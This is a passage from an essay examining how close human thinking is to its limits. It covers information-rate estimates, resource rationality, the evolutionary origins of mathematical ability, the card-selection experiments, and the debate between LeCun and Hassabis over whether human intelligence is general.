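Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. They measure this rate as the entropy, or uncertainty, of what a person might do in the next second, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible action. They count only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

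An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Zheng and Meister put this more simply: in the next second, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters. They found similar rates for other activities:

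| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | one of 2^65 arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | one of 2^226 orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second, 1 bit each | 28 to 45 |
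| Speaking | recordings in 17 languages | 39 |

The cube and card results matter most because slow fingers can't explain them. The table shows that 10 bits per second is only an order of magnitude, though some of the higher entries are probably too high. Zheng and Meister derive the reading rate from how long the eye rests on each group of letters, but Xie and Alanwar give an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, which is only about 20 bits per second. By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the ratio of input to behaviour is roughly 100 million to one.

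The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) dispute the older idea that people process information at a fixed rate. In their target-tracking experiments, people corrected for surprises at a higher rate when the task was harder. This is evidence against a fixed rate, but not against a low upper limit.

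The figure measures how quickly people can turn information into distinct choices, not how much thinking they do. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about five bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second. A mathematician who settles a yes-or-no question after ten years produces one bit. Machines can already go much faster on this measure. A language model that writes 100 tokens per second, at about four characters per token, produces around 400 bits per second by the typist's standard. Organisers of matches between people and programs in the video game StarCraft have had to limit the programs to a human rate of action.

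Zheng and Meister find the slowness hard to explain, because the brain seems to have plenty of hardware. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, had 650,000 units, about as many as there are nerve cells in a few square millimetres of cortex. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, contains enough nerve cells for 5,000 fruit flies. Yet people can follow only one conversation at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can do only one thing at a time.

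He and Zheng tentatively offer a historical explanation. The earliest brains probably steered small sea animals towards food. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it gains little from working on several routes at once. Human thought may have taken over this machinery and kept its restriction to one train of thought. If so, the restriction is an inherited design that selection could not easily replace. But the mechanism is unknown, so nobody can rule out that parallel thought has some hidden disadvantage in a brain. Machines can avoid this restriction by running many copies of the same program.

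### A young chimpanzee's memory for numerals

Some researchers have suggested that humans lost certain mental abilities as they gained others. The best-known evidence is a 2007 comparison of chimpanzees and university students by the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa. Numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touchscreen, and white squares then covered them. The participants had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals. When five numerals were shown for about a fifth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move around the screen, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and the students about 40%. Matsuzawa proposed that human ancestors had traded this kind of memory for language.

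However, Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009, the psychologists Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found that practice closed the gap for their participants too. The samples were tiny, but a few people are enough to refute the claim that no human can do what Ayumu did. Because the original comparison used untrained people, it provides little evidence that humans lost an ability. It also adds little to the ceiling claim, which is easy to establish for this task because a simple computer program could remember the positions of any number of numerals without error.

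### Near the minimum for a civilisation?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence a species needs to start a technological civilisation. Our ancestors' intelligence rose in small steps. He reasons that once a species is clever enough to start a civilisation, it will do so before selection has time to make it much cleverer. The first species to succeed should therefore be only just clever enough, and humans were the first on Earth.

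The time since farming began fits this argument, because about 12,000 years, or around 480 generations, is too short for selection to have transformed the human brain. The time before farming fits less well. The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, so more than 11,000 generations passed before anyone farmed, and many useful gene variants could have spread in that time. If greater intelligence was still raising fitness, humans could have risen well above the minimum before civilisation began. Farming also arose separately in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that people had long been clever enough and lacked something else, such as a stable climate or dense populations.

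Even if Bostrom is right about the minimum, his argument does not show how far humans are from the maximum, because the minimum and maximum could be close together. Differences between people are better evidence that typical humans fall short of what human biology allows. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence test scores, and nobody carries the favourable version of all of them. It is not known how well a person with every favourable version would think, because the effects may not simply add up.

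### What accumulated culture adds

The ability to start a civilisation may also depend more on groups than on individuals. A pupil can learn in a year mathematical methods that took centuries to develop, using much the same brain people had before writing existed. The best human performance of any past age was therefore not the limit even for human brains, and there is no reason to think that today's best is.

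Griffiths describes one way a population could reason better than any of its members. Suppose each person believes one hypothesis about the world, and the next generation chooses its teachers by how well their hypotheses predicted new evidence. If half the population believes A and half believes B, and the evidence is three times as likely under A, then three quarters of the next generation will believe A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would also give A a probability of three quarters if both hypotheses started out equally likely. Over many generations, the mix of beliefs reflects far more evidence than any one person has seen. Computer scientists call the corresponding algorithm a particle filter. The method works only if people choose their teachers for accuracy instead of, say, prestige. It also cannot spread a correct hypothesis that nobody has thought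 of.

Culture lets people work around the limits of a single brain, but it does not remove them. Mathematicians can still take in a colleague's proof only as fast as they can read it. If a discovery requires one person to master twenty specialised fields, a human lifetime may be too short to make it, even though all the knowledge is in the library. Language models also benefit from culture, because they train on the same written record.

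### Making the best use of limited means

Some researchers argue that human errors don't simply reflect poor thinking. Psychologists have documented many systematic errors in human judgement, while computer scientists admire how many different problems people can solve with one brain. Griffiths attributes both to people having little computation available, which leads them to use shortcuts, and even good shortcuts sometimes produce errors. He and Falk Lieder have developed this idea under the name *resource-rational analysis*.

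Standard theories of rational choice concern only the final action, and recommend the one with the highest expected value. Resource rationality applies the same standard to the thinking beforehand. A person should choose the computation that maximises the expected value of the resulting action, minus the value of the time and effort it uses. Continuing to think is irrational once the improvement is worth less than the extra time and effort. Lam and Zénon found that people process more information when a task is harder, which is what one would expect if people weigh benefits against effort. *Less is More* (2025) similarly treats the brain's limited capacity as a design principle that favours economy and simplicity, not merely as a defect.

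The theory that human thinking as a whole makes nearly the best use of its limited resources remains unproven. Researchers can often make a mental habit look rational by assuming that it saves enough time or effort, so the theory is convincing only where they measure those savings independently. The brain's apparent spare capacity is also a difficulty for the theory. Zheng and Meister estimate that a brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes, which they consider a vast overestimate. But they also calculate that a person who absorbed information at a memory champion's rate for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and even 1% of the upper limit is more than 100 times that amount.

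Even if resource rationality were entirely correct, human thinking could still be far below what is possible. Suppose a correct decision is worth 100 points, a guess is right half the time, and each step of thought halves the chance of error. If each step deducts 5 points, it is best to stop after three steps, with a 6.25% chance of error, because a fourth would gain only about 3 points. If each step deducts 0.05 points, it is best to take nine, with a chance of error of about 0.1%. Both thinkers make the best possible use of their means, but the first makes about 60 times as many mistakes as the second. Resource rationality would conflict with the ceiling claim only if it included the further claim that no mind's steps could use fewer resources than a human brain's. Griffiths does not make that further claim, and stresses how much more data and computation machines can have.

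## What human minds were selected for and where mathematics came from

Mathematical talent is especially hard to explain as a product of natural selection. People proved no theorems for nearly all of the species' history, and a talent for proof would not have helped them get food.

### Wallace's puzzle

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that the theory could not solve this problem. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he reasoned that selection improves an organ only as far as its owner's present needs require. Yet hunter-gatherers, some of whom reportedly counted no higher than three or five, had brains almost as large as those of European mathematicians. The average skull capacities he listed for different human groups ranged from 77 to 94 cubic inches, compared with about 30 for a gorilla. Wallace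 concluded that the human brain seemed "prepared in advance" for civilisation, and that some higher power had guided its development.

Wallace shared the prejudices of his time about the people he called savages and claimed that they hunted with no more ingenuity than jaguars or wolves. His puzzle does not depend on those prejudices. Children from any society can learn algebra when someone teaches them, so the capacity to learn it must be much older than algebra.

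Wallace returned to the subject in 1889. In *Darwinism Applied to Man*, he asked how each improvement in mathematical ability could have affected anyone's survival. The Greeks, he pointed out, owed their victory over the Persians to military training and patriotism, not to their few mathematicians. He also argued that traits essential to early humans, such as running speed, differ between people by perhaps a fifth either side of the average. Mathematical ability seemed to him to differ a hundredfold or even a thousandfold, and fewer than one person in a hundred really had it. He concluded that selection could not have produced something so rare and so uneven.

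This argument is partly right, since strong selection does tend to reduce variation. But mathematical ability has no natural unit, so "a thousand times better" has no clear meaning. Wallace's earlier essay relied on examination marks, in which the best Cambridge students often scored more than thirty times as high as those at the bottom of the honours list. Easier questions would have reduced that ratio without changing the students. Differences in training also affect such ratios. A fluent reader outperforms an illiterate adult by an infinite factor, mostly because of schooling.

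In March 1869, when Wallace was about to publish his doubts, Darwin wrote to him in *Letter no. 6684* that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child". Darwin replied publicly in 1871 in *The Descent of Man*. He argued that people everywhere had used observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason to invent weapons, traps and canoes and to learn to make fire, and that these inventions had made humans the most dominant animal on Earth. He could not understand how anyone thought a brain slightly better than an ape's would have been enough.

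This explains why selection favoured intelligence, but not why that intelligence extends to mathematics. Darwin comes closer when he remarks that an animal whose hand could throw a stone accurately or chip a flint into a tool could, with practice, make almost anything a modern craftsman makes. Selection improved the hand for a few purposes, and the improved hand then served many others. If brains are similar, Wallace's rule fails. Selection cannot improve a trait beyond what helps survival or reproduction, but a trait improved for one use may have others that never affected anyone's survival.

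### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker developed both parts of this answer. *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) takes its title from a term that John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced in 1987. Apart from fruit, nearly all food is part of an organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Most predators overcome these defences by evolving better weapons over many generations, but humans do so by working out what causes what, cooperating, and passing on what they learn. A hunter can invent a new trap in an afternoon, while the prey would need thousands of years to evolve a response to it.

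Pinker's main illustration is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö, who live in the Amazon, hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a particular cloud of insects at its entrance. They burn crusty material from old termite nests, which gives off heavy smoke, and seal the other exits where they see the smoke come out. Then they listen for the animal with their ears to the ground, and dig. On one occasion they dug several holes without finding the armadillo. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the tunnel ran. He laid the same length of vine on the ground along the line of the burrow, and they dug at the spot it marked and found the armadillo. They had solved a geometry problem that none of them could have met before in exactly that form.

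Such skills take a long time to learn. According to figures Pinker cites, men in hunter-gatherer societies produce less food than they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32.

Pinker proposes that minds selected for dealing with the physical world could come to do algebra through *metaphorical abstraction*, in which people use mental machinery for space and force to think about other things. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to Fred, and that a meeting went from three to four o'clock. The same inferences work in each case. If an object has moved from X to Y, it is now at Y and was not there before. If Michael has given Lisa a book, she has it now and did not have it before. The position of an object behaves like the value of a variable, and a push behaves like a cause. A mind that could apply these patterns to new subjects,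 and combine them into larger structures, would have some of the basic elements of science.

Children's mistakes suggest that the patterns are more than memorised phrases. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using a word for space to talk about time, a usage no adult would have taught them. Pinker also cites experiments in which spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession. This is decent evidence that people make such analogies, but weaker evidence that the analogies make mathematics possible, since a mathematician could use spatial words for an idea reached in some other way.

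Pinker also thinks that Wallace exaggerated what needed explaining. Abstract reasoning doesn't come readily to people. In most times and places, they have had exact concepts of only one and two, a word for "many", and a rough sense of larger amounts. There is no universal talent for mathematics, so a theory of human evolution only has to explain how some people could invent it and how others can learn it.

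Pinker suggests testing the theory on genes. If intelligence, language and cooperation are adaptations, then genes that particularly affect them should show signs of selection. He cited the gene FOXP2, whose mutations impair speech and grammar. In 2018, however, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a more diverse sample of human genomes and found no evidence of recent selection on it, though earlier selection remains possible. Signs of selection on such genes would show that better thinking helped people survive and reproduce, but not what kind of thinking it was.

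### Specialised mechanisms and the card experiments

If the cognitive niche is real, selection did reward some kind of problem solving, so it is less obvious that evolution "did not optimise for" general intelligence. Researchers disagree about what evolution produced instead of general intelligence, or alongside it. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argue for many specialised mechanisms, each evolved to deal with a particular problem our ancestors faced. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

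In the traditional version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to turn over only the cards needed to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The A and the 7 need turning, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that of Wason's first 128 students, only 5 got this right, 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone.

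The puzzle becomes much easier with certain subject matter. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) compare two versions with the same logical form. In one, a doctor proposes that anyone with "Ebbinghaus disease" will be forgetful, and 26% of students correctly chose the cards for the patient who has the disease and the patient who is not forgetful. In the other, teenagers may borrow their parents' car only if they fill the tank, and 76% correctly chose the cards for the teenager who borrowed the car and the one who did not buy petrol.

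| Rule | Cards counted as correct | Share choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel, so even number | A and 7 | 4% |
| Disease, so forgetful | has the disease; not forgetful | 26% |
| Borrow the car, so fill the tank | borrowed it; did not fill the tank | 76% |
| Unfamiliar rule, told as a fact about the world | the two that could break it | under 25% |
| The same unfamiliar rule, told as a bargain | took the benefit; did not meet the condition | over 70% |

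Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to a mechanism for catching cheats. In models of repeated cooperation, individuals who help everyone lose out to those who accept help and give none back. Helping can survive only if helpers can tell who has cheated. Selection should therefore have made people good at noticing when someone takes a benefit without meeting its condition, but not at spotting rule violations in general.

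Further experiments tested simpler explanations. Familiarity doesn't account for the results, because people do just as well on an invented rule that only men with tattooed faces may eat cassava root, provided the story presents cassava as a treat. Formal training doesn't help much, since students who had just finished a term-long logic course did no better than others on the ordinary version.

People also look for cheats when logic would give a different answer. Read strictly, the offer "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $50" is broken only if someone hands over a watch and receives nothing. About 70% of people instead chose to check the person who took the money and the person who kept the watch. With rules about pensions, people who took the employer's side looked for workers who had claimed a pension too early, while those who took the workers' side looked for workers who had earned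 one and not received it.

These results are good evidence that people do not apply formal logic to whatever they are given, but they are less convincing as evidence for an inborn mechanism. Most listeners would take the offer about the watch to mean that the $50 is available *only* in exchange for the watch. On that reading, someone who takes the money and keeps the watch breaks the rule, so the popular choice is logically correct, and anyone with a general understanding of bargains could reach it. Cosmides and Tooby found the same pattern among the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, but children in every society grow up with bargains and broken promises, so people everywhere could have learned to reason this way.

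The strongest evidence for a separate mechanism comes from patients with schizophrenia, who did worse than other hospital patients on general tests of logic but just as well at detecting cheats. Even this shows only that the two abilities are separate in adults, and learning can also produce specialised skills that remain intact when others are impaired.

The common answers may also be more sensible than they look. *Optimal data selection* argues that people try to judge how likely the rule is to be true, and that their usual choices are rational for that purpose. Suppose that 1% of people have the disease and 5% are forgetful. If the doctor's rule is true, 20% of forgetful people have the disease, but if the disease and forgetfulness are unrelated, only 1% do. The doctor therefore learns a lot by examining a forgetful person, but very little by examining someone who isn't forgetful, whose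 chance of having the disease is 0% if the rule is true and 1% if the two are unrelated. This defends people's habits outside the laboratory, although the instructions asked them to look for violations.

*50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) describes an analysis by Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird of 228 experiments with the puzzle. The analysis supports an account in which intuition selects the cards that match the rule and deliberation selects possible counterexamples, with no special role for detecting cheats. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that subject matter also affects reasoning in language models, which have no evolutionary history of trading food. The models learned from human writing, though, so they may have picked up the habit from people.

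### General intelligence, or a talent for learning from others

The opposite view is that selection favoured broad ability. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a review that casts doubt on a single all-purpose intelligence, describes several hypotheses of this kind. According to one, flexible thinking is an advantage in groups whose members constantly separate and regroup, because life in them creates so many unpredictable situations. According to another, large brains help animals cope with new or unusual challenges and so breed for longer, which makes up for starting later.

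In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in other animals. Among rodents and primates, as among people, individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Burkart and colleagues consider this consistent with general intelligence but call for further tests before treating the correlation as proof. Their caution is justified, because poor nutrition, parasites or harmful mutations could weaken many separate mechanisms at once, and scores on different tests would then rise and fall together even without a general ability.

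They also argue that animals can acquire specialised skills in two ways. Some skills develop automatically with fixed content, while others are learned deliberately and become automatic with practice. If so, finding a specialised skill in an adult is weak evidence that selection produced it. This also weakens the argument from the card experiments that people have an inborn mechanism for detecting cheats.

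Burkart and colleagues found most support for the idea that intelligence evolved together with learning from others. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich holds a similar view. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people survive less by working things out than by copying knowledge built up over generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers made them too, but without all the steps that remove a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and they wasted away despite eating plenty. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha. The explorers could hardly have worked out from first principles which steps mattered.

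Comparisons with apes support Henrich's emphasis. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to more than 100 chimpanzees and a similar number of children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, and far better on tests of learning from and communicating with others. *Communication for collaborative computation* concludes more generally that humans often do worse than apes on individual tasks but are far better at social learning and reading other minds. However, the comparison favoured the children on the social tests, because they had already spent two years among helpful adults and the experimenters were human.

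*The origins of human cumulative culture* argues, contrary to the usual explanation, that advanced intelligence is as much a result of culture as its cause. Other species have weaker forms of most of the abilities that supposedly made human culture possible, such as teaching. On this account, early humans came to depend on shared knowledge about finding food, and that dependence then selected for better ways of passing that knowledge on.

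These views overlap more than their supporters' arguments suggest. Someone must first discover how to make a plant safe to eat, and learners do better if they can tell a useful step from a pointless one. Conversely, the Yanomamö hunter with his vine was improvising on a technique he had learned from others. Cosmides and Tooby credit humans with "improvisational intelligence", an evolved flexibility that other animals lack, and argue that it depends on many specialised parts. Few of those involved deny that selection produced flexible problem solvers. The dispute is largely about how it did so.

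### From a sense of quantity to proof

In *How did human beings acquire the ability to do mathematics?*, written for the Mathematical Association of America, the mathematician Keith Devlin splits mathematical ability into nine simpler capacities and asks what use each one had. He distinguishes *number sense*, a feeling for the size of a collection, from numerical ability, which requires actual numbers. Many animals have number sense, which helps them judge whether rivals outnumber them or which tree has more fruit. Outside humans, numerical ability exists only in limited forms.

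Number sense is approximate, and how easily people can tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them. In 2000 Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke found that six-month-old babies could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Adults are more precise, but they still cannot tell 70 dots from 71 without counting. People can recognise the exact number of objects at a glance when there are no more than three or four.

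People seem to need words or symbols to represent larger numbers exactly. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues studied the Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon, whose language has no words for exact numbers above five. The Mundurukú compared large sets of dots about as accurately as French volunteers did. But they did badly when asked exactly how many objects remained after some had been taken from a group of more than four or five. Children in societies that count learn to represent larger numbers exactly by first learning a list of number words in order, before they know what most of the words mean. Pinker suggests that they then notice a parallel between the order of the words, positions along a line and increasing amounts. Each new word means one more than the last, and the list can continue indefinitely.

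Written notation extended this much further. Devlin mentions a system of tokens used for trade and record-keeping in the ancient Near East from around 8000 BCE. Wallace blamed clumsy numerals for the slow progress of arithmetic in Greece and Rome. The year 1888, for example, takes thirteen letters in Roman numerals and is hard to multiply by another number written the same way.

Proof requires more than number sense, because it deals with cases that nobody can count. Euclid, for example, argued that the prime numbers never run out. If all the primes in any finite list are multiplied together and one is added, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. The result's prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list is complete. Number sense is almost no help here. The reader has to imagine an arbitrary list, follow several steps in order,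 and see that the conclusion applies to every list.

Devlin suggests that throwing spears prepared the brain for chains of reasoning. A fast, accurate throw is over before the brain can correct it, so the thrower has to prepare a whole chain of muscle commands in advance. For abstraction, he follows the linguist Derek Bickerton, who described language as a way of thinking "offline", with nothing to react to and without acting. Devlin fairly calls his account a rational reconstruction. The link between throwing and reasoning, in particular, may rest only on using the word "chain" for both.

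The dates are more certain than any account of how the abilities behind mathematics evolved. Euclid worked around 300 BCE, roughly 93 generations ago, which is too recent for a new gene variant to have spread. Selection on existing variation is faster, but it requires people with more of a trait to have more children. Very few people have ever proved theorems, and there is no sign that doing so led them to have more children. Proof is therefore a by-product, however the abilities it draws on evolved.

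### Old brain regions with new uses

Abilities that arose as by-products still depend on brain circuits. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposes that reading and arithmetic, which are too recent for selection to have built circuits for them, take over older circuits that already do something similar and that experience can modify. He calls this *neuronal recycling*. It makes three testable predictions: a cultural skill should occupy roughly the same place in the brains of people from different cultures, the older function should affect how easily people learn the new one, and the two may compete for space. Reading fits these predictions well. Readers of very different scripts use nearly the same patch of the left visual cortex, next to areas that respond to faces and objects.

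The intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain, is the main candidate for a region that supports arithmetic. *The brain-structural correlates of mathematical expertise* names it as the region researchers most often report in basic number tasks, whether those tasks use numerals or groups of dots. Exact calculation also draws on other areas. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes experiments in which estimating an answer produced more activity in parietal and frontal areas, while calculating it exactly produced more in a different network that included part of the left frontal lobe. In another study, of 28 adults, one region was most active when people remembered an answer, and a wider network was most active when they worked it out.

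In 2016 Marie Amalric and Dehaene tested whether advanced mathematics uses the same machinery. They scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 people with comparable academic qualifications in other fields. Everyone judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. Some statements concerned algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, and others general knowledge. In the mathematicians, all four branches of mathematics activated a similar network of parietal, frontal and lower temporal areas on both sides of the brain. This network had little overlap with the areas for language and general knowledge, but it did overlap with areas that respond to simple numbers and formulas even in non-mathematicians. The mathematicians also had a weaker response to faces than the other participants did, in places close to some of the areas that responded to mathematics, as one would expect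 if the two compete.

This counts against the idea that higher mathematics is just a use of language, at least in trained adults. It does not refute Devlin, whose claim is about how abstraction first evolved, not where the adult brain carries it out. The overlap does not prove recycling, because each point in a brain scan averages over many nerve cells, and two tasks could use different cells in the same place. Much of the difference between the groups must also arise because only one of them understood the mathematics.

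The original function of the older circuits is also uncertain. The network responds to more than quantities. In *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, people remembered patterns made of two sounds, and the more complex patterns increased activity in the mathematical areas but not in the language areas. The network may have evolved to handle many kinds of structure, including number.

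The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez goes further, arguing in *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017) that babies and animals respond to quantity, which is not the same as number. Numbers are exact, and seven is as distinct from eight as one is from two, but number sense has neither property. He compares this to snowboarding, which depends on an evolved sense of balance but is not itself an evolved capacity. Many languages have only a few number words, which suggests that exact number is a cultural invention. Dehaene can accept most of this and still say that the invention took over circuits for quantity. The two would still disagree about how much of arithmetic those circuits already contained, but on either view mathematics itself came later.

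*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes an approach that gives even more weight to surroundings. If our ancestors began with minds much like a chimpanzee's, small changes in tolerance, attention, self-control and working memory might have been enough for them to start filling their environment with organised information. Children who grow up among number words, written symbols and teachers then develop abilities that no gene specifies. On this view, the source of mathematics lies largely in people's surroundings, and Wallace was wrong to look for it elsewhere.

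### Why ancestry explains less than it seems to

*Math and the Caveman Imagination*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, disputes the idea that mathematics is hard because our ancestors had no use for it. The physicist Brian Greene had said that nobody needed exponentials or imaginary numbers to escape a lion. Davis replies that nobody needed novels, jokes or nonsense rhymes either, yet people find these easy and pleasant. Early humans would also have benefited from better memories and a good grasp of three-dimensional geometry, which most people find difficult. They saw a parabola whenever they threw a stone and never saw a magic ring, but most readers would choose four volumes about magic rings over a few dozen pages on parabolas.

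Devlin's account suggests a reply. Stories concern people, and selection plausibly made humans attentive to the friendships and quarrels of those around them. Devlin describes mathematicians as people who have learned to follow numbers and shapes as others follow the characters in a soap opera. The parabola example also has a weakness, because throwing a stone well takes practice, not an equation. But if novels had turned out to be hard, someone could have explained that just as easily by saying that ancestral humans had no reason to stare at marks on paper for hours. Davis thinks such explanations are worth little until researchers know how the mind carries out each task. He is right about explanations of difficulty, but his objection does not affect the evidence from dates that selection never acted on proof.

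The claim that evolution did not optimise for abstract mathematics is therefore about as secure as any claim about the evolution of the mind can be. The same claim about general problem solving is much weaker. Selection probably did favour the ability to deal with new problems, but only within the range that foragers met and as far as their food and time allowed. Someone who wants to argue that human reasoning falls short of what is possible would do better to point to these limits than to claim that selection did not favour problem solving at all.

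People could still be good at mathematics even though evolution didn't select for it. None of our ancestors were selected for reading, yet practised adults read quickly and with little effort. A by-product can be as good as the abilities it draws on, and years of training can make it better. But since selection wasn't pushing people towards the limit of mathematical ability, we have one less reason to think human mathematicians are near it. How far below it they are depends more on things like the size of working memory than on what the skill was originally for.

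## Whether human intelligence is general enough to be the standard

Natural selection adapted people to the problems that foragers faced, yet people went on to prove theorems and build airliners. AI researchers disagree about whether this makes human intelligence general. The answer matters for testing machines, because those who use humans as the benchmark often defend that choice by saying that humans are the only known example of general intelligence.

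### The case that people are specialists

In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argued that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". They call two reasons for considering it general circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then concludes that humans have it. The first is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and reasoning about space. The second is that people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to medicine.

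Their main example is chess, where they say Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards because even ordinary programs beat him. On a podcast quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun explained that strong play means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, which brains lack the speed and memory to do. Carlsen's losses support the claim that human skill has a ceiling well below what is possible, but they are weaker evidence that people are specialists, because a child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and a cat can't learn them at all.

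Goldfeder and colleagues add that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. LeCun has illustrated how large these are with an example from vision. Suppose the eye sends the brain a million signals, each either on or off. There are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting them into two classes. A brain could carry out only a tiny fraction of those sortings.

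The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every physical system. Even with 300 signals, a typical sorting rule has no pattern, so storing it takes a table of 2^300 bits. That is roughly as much information as the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated the observable universe could hold. By this count any possible machine is extremely specialised too, so the count is not evidence that humans are narrower than machines could be.

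Tasks that are easy for a simple program and hard for people are better evidence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes experiments in which people plan routes between points on a map. When there are few points, people quickly find a round trip close to the shortest. When asked for the longest trip instead, they do worse than a crude method that always goes next to the farthest remaining point. People also fit shapes together well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and effectively not at all in four. Human spatial skill evidently depends on how closely a task resembles finding one's way around. Experiments like these can reveal some human blind spots, but there may be others in tasks that nobody has thought to describe.

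Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would judge a system by how fast it learns new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end.

Learning speed is an attractive measure because it doesn't require a list of human abilities. However, the definition still uses human performance as the standard for every task that humans can do, and it leaves "useful" undefined. Speed is also ambiguous, since a program that plays a million games overnight learns quickly when measured in hours but slowly when measured in games. Speed also depends on what the learner already knows. A Spanish speaker will probably learn Italian faster than a Japanese speaker will, without being more adaptable.

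### What people could do with unlimited time

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun's podcast remarks in December 2025. According to The Decoder, he wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and that brains are "extremely general". Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but claims that the brain's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He describes both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape and can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can.

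People can follow instructions in this general way. With enough paper and time, Carlsen could play as well as the best chess program by working through its code by hand. But a processor can do ten billion operations in a second, and a person doing one per second would need about 317 years to repeat them. Hassabis is describing what people could do without limits on time and memory, while LeCun is describing what they can do in an actual game.

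The ability to follow any program is also very common. An old laptop has it, if someone keeps adding storage. So does Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Hassabis therefore needs his stronger claim, that brains can *learn* anything computable.

No computer program could literally do that. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no single program can learn every computable function from examples, however many it sees. This hardly matters in practice, because a program can try candidate programs until one fits, and in this way learn any function that is computable within a fixed time limit. The main obstacle is the number of candidates. There are about 10^30 programs that are 100 bits long, and testing them at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. People learn far faster because they start with good guesses about what to try. How general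 human intelligence is in practice depends on how many kinds of problem those guesses suit, which is the question LeCun was asking.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar reply. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and say that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis's other argument is stronger. He finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Although these inventions took many people many generations, they are good evidence that human abilities extend far beyond the tasks that shaped them. But they can't show what share of all worthwhile tasks people can manage, because a list of human achievements contains only things people could do.

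### Deutsch's universal explainers

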